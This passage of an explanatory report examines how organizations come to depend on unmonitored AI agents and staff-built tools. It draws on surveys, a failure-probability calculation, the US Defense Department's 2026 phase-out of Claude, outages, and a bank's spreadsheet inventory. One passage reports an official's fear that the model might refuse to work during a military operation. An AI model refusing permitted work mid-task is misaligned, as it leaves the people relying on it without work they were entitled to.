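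Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers. Each scenario also supplied the evidence of the problem, so the auditor only had to classify faults, not find them in a working agent. There were only six scenarios, so an auditor that was right 70% of the time would have about a 12% chance of passing them all. The paper describes the test as an initial look at feasibility and gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or repair time.

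The auditor can also fail in the ways it checks for, because it depends on a model and a hosting service that other people can change. It runs only when someone starts it or connects it to a scheduler. Levy and Berger acknowledge that nothing yet checks the auditor automatically.

### The chance of a break within a year

An agent that nobody edits may still need checking, because the things it depends on can change. Suppose the invoice agent depends on seven things: the model, the online service that runs it, the connection to the mailbox, the clerk's login, the rule that sorts invoices into a folder, the layout of the invoices, and the shared table. If each has a 1% chance every month of changing in a way that breaks the agent, and these changes are independent, the chance of at least one such change within a year is about 57%.

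Each dependency then has a 99% chance of getting through a month without a breaking change. Seven dependencies over 12 months make 84 such chances, and the agent has an unbroken year only if all 84 turn out well:

1 − 0.99^84 ≈ 0.57

So the agent has about a 57% chance of breaking at least once in a year. A company with 100 agents like it should expect about 84 breaks a year, or seven a month.

The 1% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.5% a month the chance is about 34%, and at 2% it is about 82%. The calculation also assumes the risk stays the same all year and the dependencies fail independently. If all seven came from one supplier and always broke together, the chance for a single agent would fall to 11%, but every other agent using that supplier would break at once, as in a provider outage.

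The calculation also does not distinguish between an agent that stops and one that keeps running but starts to make mistakes. If half of the breaking changes caused this second, silent kind of failure, the chance of at least one silent failure in a year would be about 34%.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that new models could break professional teams' working agents, because engineers had fitted the instructions and tests to the old model's behavior. One team ran old models alongside the new ones for this reason. It could do this because its engineers knew which model each agent used and had noticed the problem. An employee who builds an agent on an online service may not know that the model has changed.

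### Surveys of unapproved AI use

Many surveys measure unapproved AI use, but none measures how many organizations depend on agents that nobody is watching. The surveys' results vary widely depending on who answers and what counts as unapproved use. The best academic source is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a worldwide survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which sells advice on AI. Two TechRadar articles, Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) and Hale's *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (2026), give higher or more recent figures for office workers. Those figures appear to come from PagerDuty and Ricoh, which both sell technology to employers. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) gives a figure for agents specifically, and TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without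 IT approval* (2026) counts organizations instead of people.

| Source | Whom the figure describes | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI at work | Having used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI at work | Having used AI in a way that broke the employer's policies | 44% |
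| Udinmwen | Office workers | Secretly using banned AI tools | Two-thirds |
| Hale | Workers | Using unapproved tools every month | Half |
| Microsoft | Employees, according to a survey of data security professionals | Having turned to unapproved AI agents for work | 29% |
| TechTarget | Health-care organizations | Deploying AI without IT approval | 72% |

The Melbourne survey's headline figures include everyone who gave an answer other than "never" when asked how often they had done something at work. By that measure, 44% of respondents had broken a policy, with 13% doing so "rarely" and 31% at least sometimes. The true share could be higher, even though the survey was anonymous, because people tend to understate behavior they consider improper.

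Misuse was more common among employees at organizations that had banned generative AI (67%) than at those with no policy (33%). That fits Haag and Eckhardt's hypothesis that bans lead people to hide what they use. But under a total ban every use breaks the rules, so some of the gap would exist even if bans had no effect on behavior. Organizations may also impose bans because staff were already misusing AI.

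The same survey comes closest to measuring dependence. It found that 43% of employees had at least sometimes felt unable to complete their work without AI. This figure measures people's reliance on tools they use themselves, usually chatbots. It would include an employee who struggles to write emails without ChatGPT, but could miss the finance analyst, whose payment report relies on an agent the analyst has never used. The data are also from 2024, before agents were widely used.

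Official statistics are more careful but less detailed. The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey asked people whether, at work, they used AI "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that the answers correlated strongly with businesses' reports of their own AI use (0.86 across 303 combinations of industry and country). The survey is therefore a good guide to where people use AI, but the question does not cover whether they have permission, how often they use it, or how deeply it has become part of their work.

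The share of organizations where somebody uses an unapproved tool is almost bound to be high. If each of a company's 1,000 employees has an independent 1% chance of using one, it is nearly certain that at least one does. TechTarget's 72% therefore gives little idea of how much unapproved AI a typical hospital has.

### How a security survey became a claim about employees

Microsoft's 29% is the most relevant of these figures because it concerns agents. The Microsoft report that popularized it states that 29% of employees "use unsanctioned AI agents for work tasks". The figure comes from a survey that Microsoft commissioned from the research agency Hypothesis Group, which surveyed about 1,700 data security professionals in July and August 2025. Microsoft later changed the wording again on a news page, to 29% of employees who "report using" such agents, which wrongly implies that employees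 answered the questions themselves.

The 29% is weak evidence of how many people use unapproved agents. Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), which is based on the same survey, gives other percentages of employees "among surveyed data security decision-makers", such as the share who use personal logins for AI. The 29% may also be the average of what security staff believe about their colleagues, who have a reason to hide unapproved use from them. If the respondents were instead describing their own habits, the figure applies to security professionals and not to employees in general. The report also found that 38% of decision-makers worried about staff using agents without approval or human oversight. This result is sounder because the survey asked people about their own concerns.

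A figure from IBM changed in a similar way. Canale and Soulis cite IBM's 2025 study as finding that one in five organizations had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI. But The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company* reports that all 600 organizations IBM studied had suffered a breach of some kind, so the figure covers one in five breached organizations, a much smaller group than one in five of all organizations.

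### Counting agents

Microsoft reported that in November 2025 more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with its tools for non-programmers. The figure comes from telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, so it doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit. An agent counted as active if someone had deployed it to production and it had interacted with a user or run by itself at least once in 28 days. A company of 50,000 people would therefore qualify with one agent that had answered one question. The figure shows that staff at most very large American companies have access to these tools and that somebody has tried them, but it is weak evidence of how much work depends on the results. It also excludes agents built with other companies' tools.

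The security company Reco found that four in five of the AI tools in its telemetry operated without IT oversight, and that small and midsize companies averaged 414 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees. Reco sells software that finds and secures such tools, so its customers may have more of them than other companies do, or may just be more worried about them. According to The Next Web, the tools include browser extensions, meeting assistants and AI features inside software that a company already pays for. Few of these would count as agents built by employees.

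Reco's chief executive, Ofer Klein, told The Next Web that the company commonly finds orphaned agents when it first examines a customer's systems. Typically, an employee connects an agent for a three-month project and later moves to another department, while the agent keeps its access. Klein said that people often discover problems almost by accident, such as when an auditor asks who owns an agent and nobody is sure. Klein has a commercial interest in describing this problem, but his account closely matches what happened in the legal department and the hospital. The Next Web adds that shutting down every unknown tool could cause new problems, since some may already do useful work.

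For *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and surveyed 370 executives. They report that some companies have accumulated thousands of unmonitored agents, many of them in the hands of non-technical staff. They do not say how many companies had this problem, and their survey asked executives what they considered important, not how many agents they had. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

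Agents usually run with their creator's permissions, so anyone who can use an agent may be able to see what its creator can see. In the interviews, a health care practitioner gave the example of an employee who can access patient records sharing an agent with a colleague who can't. The colleague can then get the records by asking the agent. The clerk's invoice agent would have the same flaw if colleagues could question it, because it can read the whole accounts mailbox.

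Forecasts are even weaker evidence. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents in 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The average would have to grow more than 21-fold each year for three years. Gartner does not explain its method or define "agent" in its announcement.

The definition of an agent matters because companies use the word loosely. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports on a VentureBeat survey that asked 107 enterprises what share of their AI systems actually carried out complex, multi-step work. Of the respondents, 16% put it above half, and 35% said it was a quarter or less, with basic assistants making up most of the rest. In the same survey, 21% controlled agent spending only by checking records afterwards.

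Few organizations think they have agents under control. Gartner states that 13% believe they have the right governance for them. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, in which 21% reported a mature model for governing agents. Both figures are leaders' assessments of their own organizations, and Gartner and Deloitte both sell advice on the subject. Still, leaders seem to have little reason to report a weakness their organizations don't have.

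### Agents that engineers build

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or at the pilot stage. The teams were mostly professional engineers, which makes the study a useful contrast with the legal department.

These engineers limited their agents' autonomy. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of respondents relied on people to check the output. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents could read other systems but not change them. Only 8% of the agents in the survey mainly served other software, so a person usually saw the result before anything else happened.

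The invoice agent also follows a fixed sequence, but by July nobody regularly checks its output, which feeds automatically into a payment report. The engineers' precautions could lapse in the same way. Pan and colleagues describe each system at one point in time, so they cannot show whether the people checking the output in 2025 were still reading it carefully a year later.

The researchers also grouped pilots with production systems. Six of the 20 systems they examined in interviews were pilots, and all six already served real users. This shows that engineering teams, too, use the label "pilot" for systems that do real work, though it does not show that anyone depended on those pilots.

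The study probably describes unusually successful and well-run agents. Companies chose whether to take part, and the researchers found many participants through their own contacts, agent-building events and an online course. The researchers warn against using their percentages to estimate how common each practice is. Staff who build agents alone, like those in the legal department, were unlikely to appear in the study.

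### Official pilots that stall

If most AI trials fail, critical dependencies may be rare even if there are many trials. The best-known evidence that most trials fail comes from *State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Fortune (2025), the report found that about 5% of AI pilots brought rapid revenue growth, while the great majority stalled and had little or no measurable effect on profit. Headline writers turned this into a 95% failure rate.

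Accounts of the sample differ. According to Fortune, the researchers held 150 interviews with company leaders, surveyed 350 employees and studied 300 publicly known deployments. IDM's *Shadow AI Economy Bypasses IT Governance* also mentioned more than 300 public projects, but said the interviews were with representatives of 52 organizations.

The figures behind the headline are less bleak. According to Rossman Partners' summary of the study, *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60% of organizations had evaluated specialized AI systems for business, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had one in production. So about a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot had reached production, and some of the others may still have been running theirs. More than 80% of organizations had tried general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and about 40% had deployed them.

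A pilot can also fail by this measure and still become critical. The invoice agent saves a clerk some typing, a saving that would never show up in a manufacturing company's profits. A researcher looking for measurable returns would count the agent among the 95%, even while the company was using the agent's output to pay its suppliers. The MIT study is therefore good evidence that many official projects disappoint the people who pay for them, but much weaker evidence that organizations switch them off.

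### Whether staff-built tools follow a different path

The MIT study also found that many employees had started using AI tools without waiting for official projects. VentureBeat quotes its finding that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools. The Law Gazette highlighted its example of a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month consumer product to the specialized contract-analysis tool their organization had bought for $50,000.

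Official pilots are probably more likely to end than tools that staff build themselves. A pilot has a budget and usually a date when someone must decide whether to pay for more, so it ends unless a manager acts. The lawyer's subscription renews every month, and the clerk's agent runs every morning and costs nothing, so both continue until somebody stops them. An official project must also satisfy buyers, security staff and accountants. A homemade tool only has to satisfy the person who made it, so it is more likely to fit the work and less likely to have been tested.

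The published figures do not prove this. The MIT study counted official pilots from the start, including those that never produced results, but it counted personal tools only if people were still using them. This survivorship bias would make staff-built AI look like a success even if employees had abandoned 95% of the agents they built, the same share that made official pilots look like a failure. Most of the personal use in the study was also of chatbots, which people can stop using without breaking anything. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* cites industry analyses showing that unapproved AI applications often stay in organizations for long periods, but this finding also covers only the applications that lasted.

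Official tools are also becoming harder to distinguish from unofficial ones. An employee who builds an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio may be using a platform that the company bought and approved, even though nobody has reviewed the agent. The agent may also lack the budget, owner and support contract that the platform has. Levy and Berger do not say whether the legal department's agent was of this kind.

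Operators of platforms like this could supply the missing evidence, because they can see when someone created an agent, how often it runs, and whether its creator's account is still active. But to learn whether an agent had become critical, someone would still have to ask the people who use its output what they would do if the agent stopped.

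## Removing Claude from the US Department of Defense

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US government agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. He gave the Department of Defense, which his administration calls the Department of War, six months to phase it out. Claude was by then part of daily work at the Pentagon, so officials had to find out which work could continue without it.

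The department had approved Claude, so its use was not shadow IT. But staff had built their own agents and workflows with it, and nobody seems to have decided that the military should depend on one company's model.

### A prototype agreement and a single supplier

Claude reached the military's classified networks before the department had its own large agreement with Anthropic. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use. It worked through Palantir, a data-analysis company that hosts Claude inside secure military networks.

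Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Department of Defense was a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", a type of contract exempt from many of the usual federal purchasing rules. The department could spend up to $200 million under it but had not committed to spending that amount. Anthropic was to develop working prototypes and adapt them to the department's data. Although the new work was for prototypes, the same model was already in production elsewhere in the department. Anthropic said when it announced the agreement that Claude was already part of mission workflows on classified networks.

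In February 2026 Claude was still the only one of the most capable models on the department's classified networks, although the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) had announced awards for Google, OpenAI and xAI with the same ceiling as Anthropic's. In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, a defense official said this was because Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplied the largest part of the department's cloud computing for military operations.

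One of Claude's most important uses was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work, and Palantir took its place.

In January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether US forces had used its AI in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering and chief technology officer, began to worry that the software might fail or refuse to work during a future operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account, given on a podcast,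 of what happened when he told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon", who realized they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but less reason to exaggerate how long the leadership had overlooked it. Defense One reported that in late February the department was still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products.

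### A deadline that moved twice

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The department later narrowed the ban to work on defense contracts. Anthropic sued, and on August 27 a federal judge in California blocked the ban but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld a supply-chain-risk designation made under a second law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear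 its Pentagon case*, 2026).

The deadline for removing Claude changed as the order passed down the hierarchy. The dates below come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announced the ban and a six-month phase-out | August 27 |
| March 6 | Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, allowed 180 days | September 2 |
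| April 2 | Davies issued a nearly identical memo with a new 180 days | September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issued its own order | Not reported |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors | September 1 |

The Air Force took seven weeks to produce a memo less than a page long, and the laboratory sent its letter seven weeks after that. By then, 98 of the 180 days had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier.

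On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move on classified systems was complete and the rest was on track for the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had therefore missed its first two deadlines but still had time to meet the third.

### What officials and contractors found

In March, two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that the system used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. One of them said that Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of Maven.

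How much Palantir had to rebuild would depend on what Claude did there. Ordinary code that Claude wrote can keep running without Claude, although the programmers who maintain it lose a tool they were used to. A prompt needs a model each time it runs, so somebody has to test whether the new model interprets it the same way.

Developers had also built agents to sift through large amounts of data, and expected to lose them when the department switched suppliers. One Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. These new workflows increased their reliance on Claude while they were supposed to be phasing it out.

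One official said that staff who had used Claude to search large datasets had in some cases gone back to doing it by hand, with software such as Microsoft Excel. This was presumably possible because Claude had been on the classified networks for less than two years and people remembered the old method. After ten years, many of the people who knew it would have left.

Contractors had a harder job, because they had to find uses of Claude they might not have known about. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave them until August 1 to report every use of Anthropic's products anywhere in their systems. If a contractor bought a document search program whose maker paid another company to translate the documents, and that company used Claude, the contractor's own records would show only the search program. This is the reverse of an undeclared consumer, because the company does not know whose product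 it relies on. In *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, pointed out that contractors might also struggle to make sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

Davies could exempt a use from the deadline only if it directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that only Davies could grant exemptions and that each request needed a plan for reducing the risk. Turner expected a flurry of requests. The number of exemptions Davies approved would be a better guide to critical dependence than staff complaints, because each applicant had to explain why no alternative would work.

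### Dependence, preference or delay?

Some of the work was technically difficult. Defense One's sources said operators would have to change how they fed data into the models, reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that a replacement worked as expected. Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described a more modest role to Scientific American. She said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, on top of existing software and with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. CBS News' source similarly said Claude's main task was to sift and summarize intelligence reports. The agents that developers described to Reuters could fit this account if they only searched data, but the reports do not give enough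 detail to tell.

Many staff preferred Claude. One IT contractor told Reuters that it was "the best" and that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Preference can look like dependence from outside, since people who lose a better tool will complain and work more slowly even if they can manage without it. The return to Excel is evidence of lost productivity, but it also means that those tasks continued.

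Others delayed because they expected a settlement. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to phase Claude out slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. This could be sensible. If rebuilding an agent takes ten days and there is a 40% chance that the ban will end first, waiting saves four days of work on average, as long as there is still time to do the work later. Some officials and contractors also considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

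The order in which systems moved suggests that motivation and staffing mattered at least as much as technical depth. Maven should have been among the last to move if technical difficulty had set the pace, but Michael said in September that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", while about a tenth of the total had yet to move. Palantir had engineers to do the rebuilding, and its Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion. An office with a few homemade agents had much less reason to hurry and perhaps nobody to do the work. This evidence relies on Michael's account, however, and he wanted the move to look successful.

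Some contractors quickly started replacing Claude. An investor quoted in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* said that ten of the firm's start-ups had stopped relying on Claude for defense work within days and were replacing it. They had not yet finished, and small companies probably had fewer systems to change.

The phase-out also cannot show what would have happened if Claude had stopped overnight, the possibility that had alarmed Michael, because the department kept Claude for urgent work until it had a substitute. The military went on using Claude in the war with Iran after the ban, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not want troops "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

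### Replacing the model and retraining its users

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The magazine concluded that the swap takes minutes but retraining people takes much longer. Palantir had an interest in reassuring its customers, but the source's claim is plausible if it means only connecting a different model to existing software.

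Getting approval for a new model takes longer than installing it. Any replacement for Claude had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". The department could therefore wait half a year for a replacement even if the model was quick to change and staff had nothing new to learn.

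Kahn's worry about retraining was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Experienced users have learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers to check. With a new model, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. Suppose the invoice agent often misread handwritten dates, and a clerk learned to check them. If its replacement reads handwriting well but sometimes confuses two suppliers with similar names, the clerk will keep checking the dates and the company may pay the wrong supplier. According to Scientific American, the people who had built the most customized workflows were the most exposed.

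This is a good reason to supervise a new model closely for the first few months, but it is a prediction. Nobody has published error rates from before and after the change, or how long staff took to learn the new models. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. If he is right, some people adjusted quickly, but the models' speed and popularity don't show whether users were catching their mistakes.

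### How the estimates compared with the result

People who estimated how long removal would take were often estimating different things.

| Source of estimate | Time | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Defense One's sources, before the ban | Three months or longer | Getting an equally powerful model onto classified networks |
| Defense One's sources, before the ban | Twelve months or longer | Replacing what Claude could do |
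| Hegseth | Six months | Ending the department's use of Claude |
| Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security | 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system that replaces an existing one |

In MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*, Michael predicted that disruption would be "minimal" because workflows were very similar from one model to another. But in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected it to take more than a month just to start moving away from the products in use in Iran.

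The estimate of three months or longer is harder to judge. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's official blacklisting, according to Scientific American, and Michael said when he made his forecast that the department had already deployed OpenAI's models. On May 1, the department signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their models on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). But on June 8, more than three months after the ban, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the department was still testing replacements for its classified systems. Some users may therefore have had a substitute within weeks while others waited much longer.

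By September 10, 195 days after the ban, the department had completed about 90% of the move. At that average pace, the last tenth would take about three weeks, which fits Michael's forecast, although the hardest cases often come last. The removal would then take about seven months in total, slightly longer than Hegseth allowed and much shorter than Saunders's 12 to 18 months.

Saunders was not necessarily wrong. The figure was for replacing an old system with a new one, while Palantir could keep Maven and change the model inside it. The department also had unusually strong reasons to speed up its approvals, so an ordinary change of supplier might have taken as long as Saunders said.

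It is also unclear whether Michael's 90% measured systems, users or the amount of computing, and tasks that staff had abandoned or moved to Excel might count as finished. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, and complained of being unable to build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how Claude differs from its replacements.

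No one has published a total cost for the move. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models substantial but gave no figure. A full account would include the rebuilding at Palantir, security reviews, contractors' searches and the hours staff lost working by hand.

Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Having several suppliers gives the department alternatives if one withdraws, but somebody still has to test each prompt and agent with a second model before it is needed. The number of agents is also likely to grow. In July 2026, the GenAI.mil task force was in Hawaii training sailors of the US Pacific Fleet to build them.

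### Outages and retired models

An outage also tests dependence, but it is much shorter and comes without six months' warning. On June 2, 2026, errors affected several Claude models, Claude Code, and the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, wrote that workflows around the world temporarily stopped. It said that during such an outage, programmers slow down, customer-support bots stop responding, and automated data processing stops. This is plausible, but Thoughtworks named no affected company and gave no figure for lost hours or money. It also mentioned jokes about engineers having to write code again, but these are only anecdotal evidence of annoyance.

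OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records more than 2,000 reports of another outage and a return to service within an hour. The reports show that many people noticed the outage, but not how much work stopped. They also leave out failures in automations such as an invoice agent that runs at six in the morning, because nobody was watching them.

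Short outages miss many automations. If the invoice agent runs for a few minutes once a day, an hour-long outage at a random time has about a 1 in 24 chance of hitting it. For a weekly job, the chance is about 1 in 168. An organization that gets through several outages may therefore still have automations that cannot run without the model. It would learn more by recording what stopped, who noticed and what they did instead. Some engineers plan outages to collect this information.

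Thoughtworks suggests simpler fallbacks, such as ordinary keyword search when AI search fails. It is more cautious about switching automatically to a second model, because someone has to keep testing the system with both. Using the same model through a different host avoids some of that work, but it only helps if the first host fails. It would not have helped the Pentagon, which had to give up the model itself.

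Models can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the customer. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* that US officials ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company suspended its top models. More routinely, suppliers retire old models when they have newer ones to sell. A retirement is more like the Pentagon's phase-out than an outage is, because the old model does not come back and customers have to adapt their prompts and habits to another. A retirement is usually easier than the phase-out, though, because the replacement can come from the same supplier under the same contract.

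Notice of a retirement helps only if it reaches the people who use the model. For the invoice agent, an email to the account holder would go to a clerk who now works in sales. Large organizations can be slow to pass on a notice even when no one has changed jobs. If a supplier had given the Pentagon 90 days' notice on April 2, it would have retired the model eight days before the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its July letter to contractors.

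## A bank's attempt to list its critical spreadsheets

A good inventory, which is a maintained list of systems with their purpose, owner, importance and status, would have let the Pentagon look up who used Claude. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes how hard it was to compile one at an unnamed mid-sized international bank. Chambers and Hamill worked on the project, and the bank suspended it before they could finish.

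The bank was growing fast and dealing in more complex financial products, and its official systems repeatedly fell behind. Staff filled the gaps with spreadsheets, databases and small programs. The bank's external auditors then remarked that it depended heavily on complex spreadsheets, particularly to produce its financial accounts. The bank replaced the spreadsheet that had drawn the most criticism, but the general problem remained in several departments. The operational risk department, whose job is to limit losses from causes such as human error and failed systems, began to gather information, and the IT department started a project to address it. A steering committee of department heads met monthly to guide the work.

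### Deciding what was critical

The bank wanted its managers to concentrate on the applications that mattered. An application counted as business critical if it met any one of six tests:

1. Staff used it for financial or regulatory reporting.
2. It could change the financial statements by a material amount.
3. Staff used it to decide on significant investments or spending.
4. Staff used it to run a core business function.
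5. It supported decisions about actual or potential revenue.
6. The bank sent it to people outside.

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had suggested rating spreadsheets by complexity as well as use. Chambers and Hamill found this unsuitable for a bank where transactions of more than €1 billion were common, because even a simple spreadsheet could cause a large loss. Their tests, like Croll's criticality scale, therefore leave out complexity. The invoice agent would have met the fourth test by July, since paying suppliers is arguably a core business function.

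The tests left a lot to managers' judgment. Almost any spreadsheet on a trading desk supports decisions about potential revenue, so a cautious manager could list them all. The second test requires a manager to guess how large an error might be, and people who trust their own spreadsheets will probably guess too low.

Four groups shared the duties. Business managers had to list their critical applications, take responsibility for the risks, and either apply controls or move the work into the bank's main IT systems. Operational risk owned the policy. IT owned the control standards, which set minimum requirements for managing versions, approving changes, limiting access, recovering from failures, documenting and testing. Internal audit enforced the rules. Before a department built a new application, its manager had to consult the head of IT so that the bank could avoid duplicates and add the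 application to the inventory immediately.

### What the inventory missed

The project team sent every manager a spreadsheet template with fields for each application's name, owner and software, how many people used it, how often they changed it, and whether anyone checked its quality. The team then combined the answers into a list for the whole bank.

Getting managers to reply took a lot of effort, and the team still doubted that the managers had declared everything important. Some listed too many applications and others too few. Chambers and Hamill did not think the omissions were necessarily sinister. Some tools were so routine that staff no longer thought of them as applications. In other cases, managers assumed that a tool was someone else's responsibility. The team found several highly critical applications that nobody had listed because nobody felt they owned them.

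This last problem follows from how the team collected the information. If managers list only the applications that belong to their departments, one that belongs to nobody will be missing even if they all answer honestly. The invoice agent would have been missing from such a list after October. The clerk, now in sales, would not have thought to list an accounts tool, and the new person in accounts might not have known it existed.

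Managers also had a reason to list too few applications, since each one they declared brought them more work. The bank's measure of progress could have made this worse, because it was the share of each department's declared critical applications that had no quality checks. A department that declared ten applications, four of them without checks, had a figure of 40%. It could cut that to 25% by leaving two of the four off its list, without checking anything. Chambers and Hamill do not report that any department did this, but the measure could not have revealed it.

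The bank could have tested the managers' list against a second one, made by having auditors trace each figure in the published accounts back to its source. If they had found 40 critical applications, 30 of them on the managers' list, the managers would have declared three-quarters of the critical applications behind the accounts. Tracing can find applications without owners because it doesn't depend on people reporting what they own. But it is slow and would miss anything that did not feed into the accounts.

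Even a complete list would soon have gone out of date. Chambers and Hamill thought software could help find spreadsheets but could not identify which ones were critical, so managers would still have to assess their own, under threat of sanctions from internal audit. *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse* gives no data to support its prediction that manual controls will decay within about a year, but this is plausible for inventories because few people use them in their daily work. If the payment report is wrong, a supplier complains, but a wrong entry in an inventory can go unnoticed until somebody needs it.

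### Why controls could not simply be added

One of the bank's spreadsheets checked that the official system for processing trades agreed with another official system, the general ledger, which is the bank's main accounting record. The spreadsheet loaded a report from each system, split the text into columns and built summary tables to compare them. A 400-line macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, automated part of this. Someone had created the macro by switching on Excel's recorder and carrying out the steps by hand while Excel turned them into code. A member of staff still had to edit the results heavily afterward because the original reports were deficient.

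The control standards assumed that an application did most of the work itself. Here, even if the bank had numbered every version and restricted who opened the file, it would not have known whether that day's edits were right. To test the result, somebody else would have had to produce the whole comparison independently. Chambers and Hamill concluded that the bank had to rebuild the application so that it could check each stage of the editing. For example, if the two systems spelled a client's name differently, a rebuilt version could use an approved list of matching names instead of relying on someone to correct the name every time. A second person could inspect that list.

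Many applications needed help of this kind, and few departments had the skills to provide it. More than 70 people came to the project's Excel training sessions. All used Excel regularly, but only five had ever taken a course in it, and none knew about its built-in tool for tracing errors in formulas. The queue for IT development was long, so few applications could be moved into the main IT systems soon.

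Bank staff sometimes spent considerable effort maintaining data and producing reports that the main systems could easily have produced, because nobody had checked whether they could. An inventory can reveal such duplication. Behrens and Sedera had explained unofficial systems at their university as a response to gaps in the official ones. The bank's list also showed where its current systems fell short, so the team passed it to the people planning the future ones.

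The project progressed most in its later stages, when the team worked directly with the finance department on several key spreadsheets. Users cooperated more when the team offered to save them time as well as reduce risk.

### Why the project stopped

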